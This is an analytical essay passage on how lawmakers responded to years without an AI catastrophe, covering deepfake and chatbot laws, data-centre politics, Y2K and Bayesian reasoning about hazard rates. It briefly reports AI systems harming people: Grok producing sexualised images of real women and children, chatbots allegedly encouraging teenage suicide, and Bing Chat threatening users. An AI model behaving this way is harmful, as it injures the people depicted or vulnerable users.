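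If the record of no disasters had persuaded officials, they should have cited it more often as it grew longer. The table shows no such increase. In July 2024, when the record was still short, Cruz said he had never seen such damage, which was a stronger version of his argument from 2023, when there was hardly any record. Vance and Trump didn't use the record in 2025, when it was most reassuring. However, these are only a few prominent statements among the many that politicians make about AI. Counting how often each argument appears in several years of hearing transcripts would test the pattern better.

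No senior official appears to have said publicly that they stopped fearing an AI disaster because none came. We should expect some to have said so if the lack of disasters had changed their minds. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who complained to Meta about LLaMA in 2023, were still pressing for stronger rules at a hearing on 30 September 2026. Hawley wanted AI companies to face the same liability as other manufacturers, and Blumenthal ridiculed the idea that a company could be "morally bound" by a voluntary pledge, according to Akshaya Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Biden's officials didn't announce a change of mind either, and they lost power to people who had opposed their policy from the start.

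The most prominent person to change his public position was an executive, Sam Altman. He had asked Congress for regulation in 2023. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said some policy was good but "it's easy for it to go too far", according to Axios. He and the other executives there stressed competition with China, and all had a commercial interest in light regulation. In September 2026, Altman agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down.

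The lack of officials admitting that they lost interest is only modest evidence that they didn't, because people who lose interest in a danger rarely announce it. A senator who was worried in 2023 might have scheduled a hearing on AI safety, found by 2025 that voters never asked about it, and scheduled one on data centres instead. He might not even notice that he had changed his mind. John Thune, the Republican who introduced an AI safety bill with Klobuchar in 2023, could be an example. By 2025 he was Senate majority leader, and he did not respond when the Houston Chronicle asked him and other Republicans who had worked on AI rules for comment. He may have lost interest, but there are many other possible explanations for his silence, including reluctance to contradict Trump.

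In September 2026 Thune and Klobuchar were revising that bill, and Cruz was working with them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Early drafts reportedly made AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause. Cruz had opposed the original bill. If the summer's incidents moved him towards regulation, the earlier lack of incidents had probably made it easier for him to resist it. But he may have had another motive. In 2025, after he failed to stop states from regulating AI, people were already saying that he was planning a national law.

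The statements show that officials used the absence of disasters mainly as a justification. Cruz opposed new rules before there was a disaster-free record to cite, and Trump still opposed them after that record had ended. The absence of disasters probably also had some causal effect, by making their position easier to defend. If AI had helped someone kill a thousand people in the spring of 2024, Cruz could not have called the dangers theoretical that July, and Newsom would have had to defend his veto. But Trump's response to the 2026 break-ins suggests that an incident without deaths would not have changed his mind.

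## The harms that did occur and the laws they produced

Senator Cruz was calling the gravest dangers of AI theoretical while promoting a law against an AI harm that had already happened in his state. In October 2023 a boy in Aledo, Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photos of girls at his school into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. One of the girls, who was 14, and her mother spent about nine months trying to get Snapchat to delete the images. Cruz took up their case and introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024.

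Throughout the quiet years, many lawmakers who did nothing about catastrophic risk worked on AI harms whose victims could testify at hearings about what had happened to them.

### Sexual deepfakes

Congress passed the Take It Down Act with almost no opposition, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, three months after Vance's speech in Paris. The administration had made the bill a priority, and Melania Trump campaigned for it, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026).

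The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek up to $53,088 for each violation, according to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The agency promptly sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported.

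The Take It Down Act has gaps. It punishes people who publish or threaten to publish an intimate image, but not the company whose software made it. According to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), a fake counts only if a reasonable viewer couldn't tell it from a real picture, and an ordinary swimsuit photo probably wouldn't qualify as intimate.

Both gaps mattered in January 2026, when users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis or less. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) attributes "millions" of non-consensual sexually explicit images to Grok without giving a source. The number may come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The group extrapolated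 from a sample, included pictures of people in swimwear, and couldn't know who had consented. But if even a tenth of the images were explicit and non-consensual, Grok made about three times as many in 11 days as the Telegram service of 2020 was known to have made in total.

xAI ran Grok on its own computers and could have blocked these requests from the start, but a developer's control over a model protects people only if the developer exercises it.

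Legislators then turned to the software. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which digitally undress people in photos, and by the end of July xAI had sued to block the law. Masnick (2026), writing in Techdirt, thinks the tools deserve contempt but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and expects it to fail under the First Amendment. Some US senators had similar worries about a federal bill to set up a system for reporting deepfakes but let it through committee, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

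The European Union went further and, since 2 December 2026, has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that he had decided to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms. The ban also covers general-purpose products. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that companies can't put an AI system on the EU market without adequate safeguards, such as tools to detect abuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

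NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. One day is too soon to judge a law fairly, but this one will be hard to enforce against sites hosted outside Europe. The European Commission seems to have expected this, since it immediately asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

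European politicians could see this harm among their own colleagues. According to Entrevue, the German think tank Agora Digital Transformation listed fifty European parliamentarians associated with pornographic deepfakes. But the EU was not becoming stricter about AI in general, since the package of amendments that added the ban also postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

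### Companion chatbots and young people

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers such chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed a product that made him dependent on it and had failed to protect him. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided what role its chatbot had played in her son's death.

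Chat logs record what a chatbot told a child but not what the child would have done without it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some and harmed others. To learn the overall effect, researchers would need a comparison, perhaps of young people's health before and after Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

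Regulators acted without such a study. In September 2025 the FTC, under a chairman chosen by Trump, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children. A month later, Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue.

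The evidence that companion chatbots cause suicides consisted of a few lawsuits and some alarming transcripts, so Newsom appears to have held SB 243 to a lower standard than SB 1047, which he had vetoed partly for lack of evidence. But precautions that impose little burden need less evidence, and a useless reminder to take a break would waste only a few seconds of a teenager's time. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots.

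### Cloned voices and faked video calls

Fraud has far more victims than either of these harms. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. Other criminals have telephoned parents and used cloned voices to impersonate a child in trouble.

Officials know much less about how common this is. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the FTC. That figure understates impostor fraud, because many victims are too embarrassed to complain, and it doesn't show how often the impostors used AI. If AI played a part in 5% of the reported losses, that would be about $150 million; if it played a part in half, about $1.5 billion. Reported losses rose only about 9% from roughly $2.7 billion in 2023, in a year when voice cloning became cheap and easy. This is some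 evidence that AI hadn't yet transformed the crime, although losses might have fallen without it.

Fraud had many victims, but regulators mostly responded by adapting old rules, which suggests that victims alone are not enough to produce new laws. In February 2024, after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in telephone calls covered AI voices. In September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission was considering whether to update its rule against impersonating businesses and government, this time because of how online advertising helps scammers, Newsroom America reported.

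An opinion piece in the conservative outlet Townhall (2026) gives the likely reason, which is that "fraud remains fraud". A criminal who clones a voice to steal money is already breaking the law, and police need help finding him more than they need a new offence. However, no federal law clearly covered fake nudes of adults before the Take It Down Act.

### Data centres, jobs and the 2026 exit poll

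By the November 2026 midterms, Americans were also angry about data centres, the buildings that AI runs in. A data centre can use as much electricity as a town, and people living near one may blame it for noise or higher bills. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the public was about evenly split on data centres in September 2025, with 44% in support. In an NBC News exit poll fourteen months later, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, though some limits applied only to very large sites or for a few months.

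In the same exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Advocates of AI regulation quote this figure more often than any other. It combines the 23% who said "crucial" and the 33% who said "major", as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

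However, the question combined two issues. Voters worried about their electricity bills and voters worried about human extinction would both have answered yes, so the 56% doesn't measure how many wanted laws on dangerous models.

In August 2026, researchers surveyed 1,000 adults and asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% cited environmental damage, 15% quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI or the industry, and 10% utility costs. If voters in November had similar reasons, most of those who objected to data centres were thinking mainly about local effects. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters' opinions of data centres were connected with their opinions of AI, and people who already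 dislike AI may find it easier to complain about water than about the technology itself.

Poll results also differed on how much the issue mattered, largely because the questions were different. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 42% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos just before the vote that limiting data centres was very important or the most important issue. But only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue in an October NBC poll discussed in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Voters can consider an issue very important but still vote mainly on another, such as the price of petrol.

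The results of individual races are inconclusive. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were "boosters". We can't tell whether this hurt them without knowing the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, and Republicans were doing badly everywhere for other reasons. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republican candidates had started opposing data centres too.

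Some of the anger at data centres may have been about work. Brendan Steinhauser told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres stand for people's "fear and an angst" about being replaced by AI. People can easily identify a data centre, but someone who loses a job often can't tell whether AI was the cause. Congress has so far responded to job losses mainly with proposals, including a retraining fund and a commission to study the economy, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

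### How many laws addressed each kind of harm

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American legislation, counted 47 states with laws on deepfakes by mid-2025. By the end of that year, two states, California and New York, had laws aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act but no law requiring developers to guard against such risks.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Ballotpedia's count includes laws on political deepfakes, and some deepfake laws only add a few words to an older criminal offence. Also, every state has to pass its own deepfake law to protect people everywhere, while one state can regulate most of the leading AI companies if they are based or want to do business there.

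Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

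New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Whether visible victims crowded out larger risks

Townhall's article argues that lawmakers should focus on concrete problems such as fraud and deepfakes, and distinguish what AI can demonstrably do from what "anxious futurists" imagine. On this view, attention rightly followed the evidence, since sexual deepfakes were hurting people and nobody had died in an AI-assisted biological attack.

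The opposite worry is that legislators respond to the people who write to them. Suppose one AI harm injures 10,000 people every year, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of injuring 100 million. The rarer harm is ten times worse on average, at 100,000 injuries a year. But in a typical year a senator's office would get thousands of letters about the common harm and none from victims of the rare one. If the senator let those letters guide her, she would focus on the smaller problem, even if she was sincerely trying to follow the evidence.

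Whether this happened depends partly on whether work on one kind of harm prevented work on the other, and there is little sign of that in the states. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before SB 243. New York had a law on AI companions in force before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The two states that acted on catastrophic risk were also among the first to regulate companion chatbots. Legislators who are willing to regulate AI may tend to address both kinds of harm.

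The Take It Down Act was popular enough to pass quickly, so it did not use up time that Congress would otherwise have spent on frontier models. The main obstacles to a law on frontier models were the ones that Cruz, Vance and Trump described, especially competition with China.

Visible victims made some laws safer from repeal. The national law that Trump wanted exempted child safety, so it could have removed SB 53 while leaving SB 243's protections for minors in place, although both came from the same legislature within weeks of each other.

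The laws also differ in what they require. Lawmakers were willing to ban nudification tools and imprison people who publish fake nudes, but for catastrophic risk they mostly required companies to disclose their plans and report incidents. This is a reasonable response to a danger of uncertain size, provided somebody reads the reports. If an incident injures nobody, no victim can testify, so legislators might never hear of it without a duty to report.

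## Y2K, the prevention paradox and how to tell prevented harm from absent threat

A prevented disaster has no victims, so it is hard to tell apart from a threat that never existed. The public record would look much as it does now whether filters and account bans had stopped an AI catastrophe in 2024 or there had never been any danger. People who defend precautions after a quiet period often call this difficulty the prevention paradox, though the phrase first meant something else.

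### Rose's paradox and the looser one

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the original paradox in his article on heart disease, *Strategy of prevention* (Rose, 1981). In a hypothetical town, 900,000 people each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a heart attack this year, and another 100,000 each have a 5-in-1,000 chance. The town can expect 900 heart attacks in the low-risk group and 500 in the high-risk group. If eating less salt cut everyone's risk by a tenth, the town would avoid 140 heart attacks a year. But a low-risk resident's chance would fall only from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000, so she might reasonably decide not to cut back. In the words of Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, a policy can be "brilliant for the population, but of only marginal utility for any individual".

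Rose's paradox is about motivation, since everyone in the town could agree that eating less salt works, and doctors could count the remaining heart attacks and watch the number fall. The looser paradox is about whether people can see evidence that prevention was needed. In the words of a public health book from Sydney University Press, prevention "succeeds when nothing happens", so people who see nothing happen may decide they never needed it.

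In *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur made fun of people who complained that a fortune had been spent on a millennium bug that didn't exist. In his mock-medieval story, a German town hears just before the year 1000 that the new century will bring rats, and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they paid a fortune to deal with rats that didn't exist.

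### What happened on 1 January 2000

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so 1985 became 85. A computer that stored 2000 as 00 might treat it as 1900. For example, a pension program calculating the age of someone born in 1930 would subtract 30 from 0 and get minus 30. Two-digit dates were widespread by the time governments took the fault seriously in the late 1990s.

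Programmers knew how to fix the fault by giving the year in each date four digits, but they had to search millions of lines of code to find the dates. The New York Review of Books reported before the deadline that medical devices, factories and other equipment also contained about 50 billion microchips, and that it was nearly impossible to determine how many had the fault. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the Australian economist John Quiggin cites estimates that Australia spent A$12 billion and the world as much as US$500 billion, though he suspects that the Australian figure is too high.

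New Zealand and Australia reached midnight before most of the world. An hour later, the worst failure reported in either country was a bus ticket machine that stamped the wrong date. A Slovenian magazine also printed the wrong publication date. Officials in charge of the repairs said they had succeeded even better than expected. Some defenders of the spending predicted that more faults would emerge during 2000, and one listed sixteen critical dates, including 29 February. Those dates passed quietly too, and within months governments closed programmes that they had planned to run for years.

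Quiggin, who had publicly doubted the danger before the deadline, thinks most of the money was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 20% of Italians thought the problem serious. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe suffered noticeably more than the United States or Australia. Many of America's 23 million small businesses were also unprepared, yet few reported failures.

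Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in advance. In *An echo of Y2K*, a post he blogged as John Q (2009), he notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished their repairs. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures during 1999 and 65% during 2000, or nearly twice as many. Since nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also none. This is a reasonable check on accounting programs, but a weaker one on equipment that had no financial year.

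Defenders of the repairs replied, among other things, that less prepared countries used fewer computers. Quiggin calls this claim absurd in Italy's case and points out that countries with older machines should have had more trouble.

A better reply is that one country's repairs also helped others. If an American company fixed its accounting software, an Italian firm that bought the next version got the fix without paying for the search. Quiggin answers that this doesn't fit official warnings that people had to check vast numbers of individual devices, and he asks why Australia didn't wait for other countries' repairs too. His first point is strong for the devices but weaker for software that many firms shared. On his second, a country can safely wait only if another does the work, so Australia may have overspent even if the world as a whole did not.

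Italy did repair some of its critical systems, so the comparison with it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, which also limits its relevance to AI. The comparison does support Quiggin's main recommendation, to repair a few vital systems in advance and fix the rest when they failed. He accepts that Y2K repairs prevented some minor problems and had side benefits. The New Zealand columnist Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, argued within a week of the deadline that the benefits had exceeded the costs.

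Neither the Australian nor the American government properly reviewed its Y2K programme. Australia's official account was 17 pages long, and the American one was about 30 pages without appendices. The bodies that had run the programmes wrote both accounts. Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, 25 years later, that hardly anyone on either side of the debate has changed their mind.

### Four tests of whether prevention worked

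The leaders of Arthur's town argued, but they could also have asked whether rats had overrun a neighbouring town that hired no preventers, and whether the preventers had any dead rats to show. They could have compared streets with many traps to streets with few, and asked whether anyone had found a rat at the granary door, kept out only because the wind had blown the door shut.

These questions correspond to four tests: an unprotected comparison group, recorded interceptions, less harm where there was more protection, and near misses. A near miss differs from an interception because luck, not a precaution, prevents the harm.

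Countries that spent more than Italy on Y2K had no visibly fewer problems at the new year, which counts against the largest programmes. Programmers found and corrected a great many two-digit dates, so the fault was real, but a correction prevented harm only if the uncorrected date would have caused damage. In surveys before the deadline, more than 70% of companies said that they had already experienced Y2K glitches, nearly all of which the public never noticed. These were less like near misses than small failures that staff could repair as they went along. The evidence suggests that the fault was usually cheap to fix late.

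### Open-weight models as an unprotected group

Users of open-weight models, who can remove the safeguards, are a partial equivalent of Italy in the Y2K case. If company safeguards were the main reason that AI caused no catastrophe by the end of 2025, people using open-weight models should have caused one, or at least come close.

There is no public evidence that GPT-4's refusals prevented a catastrophe. For the seventeen months after Meta released Llama 3.1, anyone with enough computing power could run, without safeguards, a model roughly as good as GPT-4. No known catastrophe followed, so the refusals are unlikely to have been preventing one.

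Attackers can also switch to open models, as a Russian military intelligence unit did after OpenAI closed its accounts. This makes the comparison more informative, because people blocked from closed models have a reason to use the unprotected ones.

The main limit of this inference is that open models were weaker, trailing closed ones by roughly three to ten months depending on the measure. The comparison is therefore fairly good for the closed models of 2023 and early 2024 but poor for those of late 2025. Open models had little or no time to match Claude Opus 4 before the end of 2025, so we can't judge from their record whether Opus 4 needed the stricter protections that Anthropic gave it.

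Other precautions protected people from both kinds of model. A bank that checks unusual payments may stop a fraud whichever model wrote the email, and a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may stop a would-be attacker whichever model he used. Like the repairs to Italy's critical systems, these measures partly protected the group. The comparison tests the safeguards that AI companies put on their models, and can't show that prevention in general was unnecessary.

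There may also have been very few attempts. Biological attacks were extremely rare before AI, so perhaps no user of an open model seriously attempted one. That wouldn't support the claim that safeguards prevented attacks, because there would have been few to prevent. But it would make the absence of known attacks weak evidence of what a determined group could have done. Failed attempts with open models could also have gone unnoticed, because no company was monitoring their use.

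### Interceptions and degrees of protection

The most convincing evidence of prevented harm would be an intercepted plan that could have caused a disaster, with a record of what stopped it and what the planners did next. Meta's refusal of hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of politicians falls well short of that. Google came closer in 2026, when it discovered hackers' plan to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. By the end of 2025, AI companies had published cases of disrupting spying, extortion and propaganda, but apparently none in which their safeguards had stopped a capable group from killing large numbers of people. They might keep such a case secret, but they would also have strong commercial and political reasons to announce it.

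To test whether more protection reduces harm, researchers need a harm that happens often, such as natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential election results for American counties. Each observation covered one county over the three years before an election, and 95% included at least one event that did $50,000 or more of damage. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national changes and earlier damage, and found that damage fell after the government spent more on preparation. They estimated that each extra dollar spent on preparation saved about $7 within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run.

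No one can compare the number of AI catastrophes at different levels of protection, because the count is zero at every level. The comparison might be possible for lesser harms, such as the sexualised images that Grok made in January 2026. If chatbots with stricter rules and similar numbers of users made far fewer of these images, that would be good evidence that company safeguards work against this harm. It would not show that they work against skilled attackers, who will try harder than casual users to get round them.

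### How people respond to near misses

Near misses can be the best warning in a record that shows no harm. A driver who nods off for a second and wakes on an empty road has reason to worry about driving tired, but he may instead conclude that he can manage it.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors. Participants read about a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss in which chance prevented failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one and significantly higher than the one who failed, so their ratings depended largely on luck.

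In further experiments, the researchers asked people to choose between safer and riskier options. In one, students used estimates of wheel damage to make daily operating decisions in a computer simulation, and some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Across these experiments, people who knew of near misses took more risk than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An official might likewise keep saying that a risk is 5% while worrying about it less each year.

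In research on floods and hurricanes, near misses made even professional risk experts less protective, according to Newswise. But the effect depends on how people understand the event. A later hurricane experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people took fewer precautions after hearing about a near miss that did no damage than after hearing nothing. Those who heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences did not relax in the same way. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first kind "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters avoided, and the second kind "vulnerable" near misses, which people see as disasters that almost happened.

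After the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, an official might conclude from Biden's easy win that elections can withstand deepfakes, or might notice that the call could have mattered in a closer race.

These experiments support the idea that a quiet record can make people careless, but most of the quiet record on AI up to 2025 consisted of warnings followed by little or no harm, which is closer to a false alarm than a near miss. Dillon describes a study of real behaviour after a false alarm in 1996, when people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and it hit North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened them later that year. The researchers found no sign that people had stopped believing warnings, and the needless evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about Fran. However, a hurricane that people can see approaching on television is harder to dismiss than a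 scientist's letter about future AI.

### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians also have to consider what voters will notice. Healy and Malhotra used the same county records to study how disaster spending affected the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. By their estimate, about $27,000 of relief bought one vote. Spending on preparation had no detectable effect on the vote, although it prevented so much damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparation.

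Voters rewarded only the relief spending that went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, and not relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris. They may therefore have been rewarding the payments more than the help with the disaster. This is no more encouraging for AI safety, since testing a model for dangerous abilities benefits everyone a little but gives no voter a direct payment.

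*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. Its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults found that 69% wanted the government to prioritize disaster prevention over relief, while 20% preferred relief. Support held up when the survey presented arguments for the other side, and majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted government also favored prevention. The sample was not random, and respondents could endorse prevention without giving anything up. But the paper also found that ballot measures to fund or require disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

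The two findings are compatible if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Reporters cover a flood and the president's visit afterwards, but few cover a strengthened levee. Politicians may then mistake voters' silence for indifference. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief from the 2035 Initiative, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If politicians made the same mistake about AI, they would have had little reason to keep working on it after 2023, whether or not they thought the danger had passed. However, none of these studies asked about AI, and a voter who has seen a flooded street may find a levee easier to value than a chatbot test.

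## How far a quiet record should change a forecast

A minister who wants to respond sensibly to several quiet years has to decide how much they should lower her estimate of the danger. She can work this out with Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, if she can say how likely those years were on each view she takes seriously. For two rival views, A and B, the rule is:

odds on A afterwards = odds on A beforehand × (chance of the evidence if A is right ÷ chance of the evidence if B is right)

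The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the evidence was equally likely under both views, the ratio is 1, and the evidence gives her no reason to prefer either.

### One quiet election and three quiet years

The probabilities in the following examples are illustrative. Suppose one adviser tells a minister there is an 80% chance that deepfakes will cause a crisis at the next election, and another says 5%. The minister thinks they are equally likely to be right. The election then passes without a crisis. The alarmed adviser had given that outcome a 20% chance and the calm one had given it 95%, so the likelihood ratio is 20 ÷ 95, or about 0.21. Even odds become 0.21 to 1, which leaves the alarmed adviser with about a 17% chance of being right.

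Now suppose the advisers disagree about catastrophes. One puts the *hazard rate*, the expected number of events per year, at 0.1, and the other puts it at 0.01. The chance of no event is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the sum of the yearly rates, so three quiet years had a 74% chance at the higher rate and a 97% chance at the lower one. If the two advisers started out equally likely to be right, the more alarmed one still has about a 43% chance of being right after those three years. It would take about 17 quiet years to discredit him as much as the single election did.

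Someone who was nearly sure in January 2024 that AI would upset a major election had good reason to change her mind by December, but she had hardly any reason to revise her forecast of an AI catastrophe unless she had expected one almost immediately.

She could also reasonably trust the alarmed adviser less on catastrophe because he was wrong about the election, if he reached both forecasts by the same reasoning. But in the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk.

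Under the statistical *rule of three*, if something has not happened in n years, the 95% upper bound on a constant hazard rate is about 3 ÷ n. After three quiet years, the bound is about one catastrophe a year, because even at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Lowering the bound to 0.1 a year would take 30 quiet years, and lowering it to 0.01 would take 300. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and hardly anyone expects a catastrophe every year. But anyone who thinks the rate is far below one a year must have a reason other than the three quiet years.

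The rule also works for repeated attempts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that this success contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The rule is only a rough approximation for so few attempts. An exact calculation shows that nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch, so the engineers could learn more from the warnings than from the earlier launches.

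### When the danger is growing

A constant hazard rate suits earthquakes better than a technology that improves every few months. If the yearly rate of catastrophes is instead 0.01 in the first year, 0.02 in the second and 0.04 in the third, the total is 0.07, and the chance of three years without one is 93%. If the doubling continues, the rates for the next three years add up to 0.56, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 43%.

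A constant rate of about 0.023 a year would also have given a 93% chance of three quiet years, but it implies only a 7% chance of a catastrophe in the next three. Because the likelihood ratio between the two patterns is 1, the minister can't use the quiet years to tell whether she faces a 7% or a 43% chance of catastrophe.

If a danger begins only when AI reaches a threshold, as it might with biological weapons, the hazard rate is zero until then and may jump at that point. The table compares this pattern with the others.

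| Hazard rate | Chance of three quiet years | Chance of at least one event in the next three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year throughout | 97% | 3% |
| 0.023 a year throughout | 93% | 7% |
| 0.1 a year throughout | 74% | 26% |
| 0.01 in the first year, doubling every year | 93% | 43% |
| None for three years, then 0.5 a year | 100% | 78% |

The pattern with the most dangerous future is also the one that made the quiet years most likely.

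If the minister doesn't know whether there is a threshold for catastrophe, quiet progress should make her calmer about the danger as a whole but can make her more worried about the next model. Suppose AI ability runs from 0 to 100. She thinks there is a 50% chance that the scale contains no threshold and a 50% chance that it contains one, which is equally likely to be at any level. Each ten-point stretch then has a 5% chance of containing the threshold. AI climbs to 60 and nothing happens. The chance of a threshold ahead falls from 50% to 29%, but the chance that it lies in the next ten points rises from 5% to about 7%, because any threshold must now be in the remaining 40 points. This assumes that a catastrophe would follow soon after AI crossed the threshold. If it would take years, reaching 60 safely is weaker evidence.

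It is as easy to imagine a hazard that shrinks as engineers fix faults and governments learn as it is to imagine one that suddenly grows. A Brookings commentary in July 2025 objected to popular stories about exponential growth, such as the one in which a few ounces of water, doubled repeatedly, leave Lake Michigan looking empty for decades and then fill it within years. Growth in a finite system has to stop somewhere, and the commentary argued that AI's rapid progress had already slowed. That claim was about AI models, so people could check it without waiting for a disaster.

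### Incidents that nobody reports

The public can count only the incidents that someone discloses, so the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of disclosure. If an average of two serious incidents happen each year and a quarter of them become public, the observed rate is 0.5 a year, and the chance of three years without a publicly known incident is 22%. If companies disclosed everything, that chance would be about 1 in 400. Disclosing only a quarter of incidents also raises the rule of three's upper bound after three quiet years from one incident a year to four.

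Casper and colleagues give an early example of a company disclosing little about a failure. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Nobody came to harm, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong that other developers could have learned from. In 2026 companies disclosed some incidents only months after they happened, so a record that looked quiet in the spring could include many more incidents by autumn.

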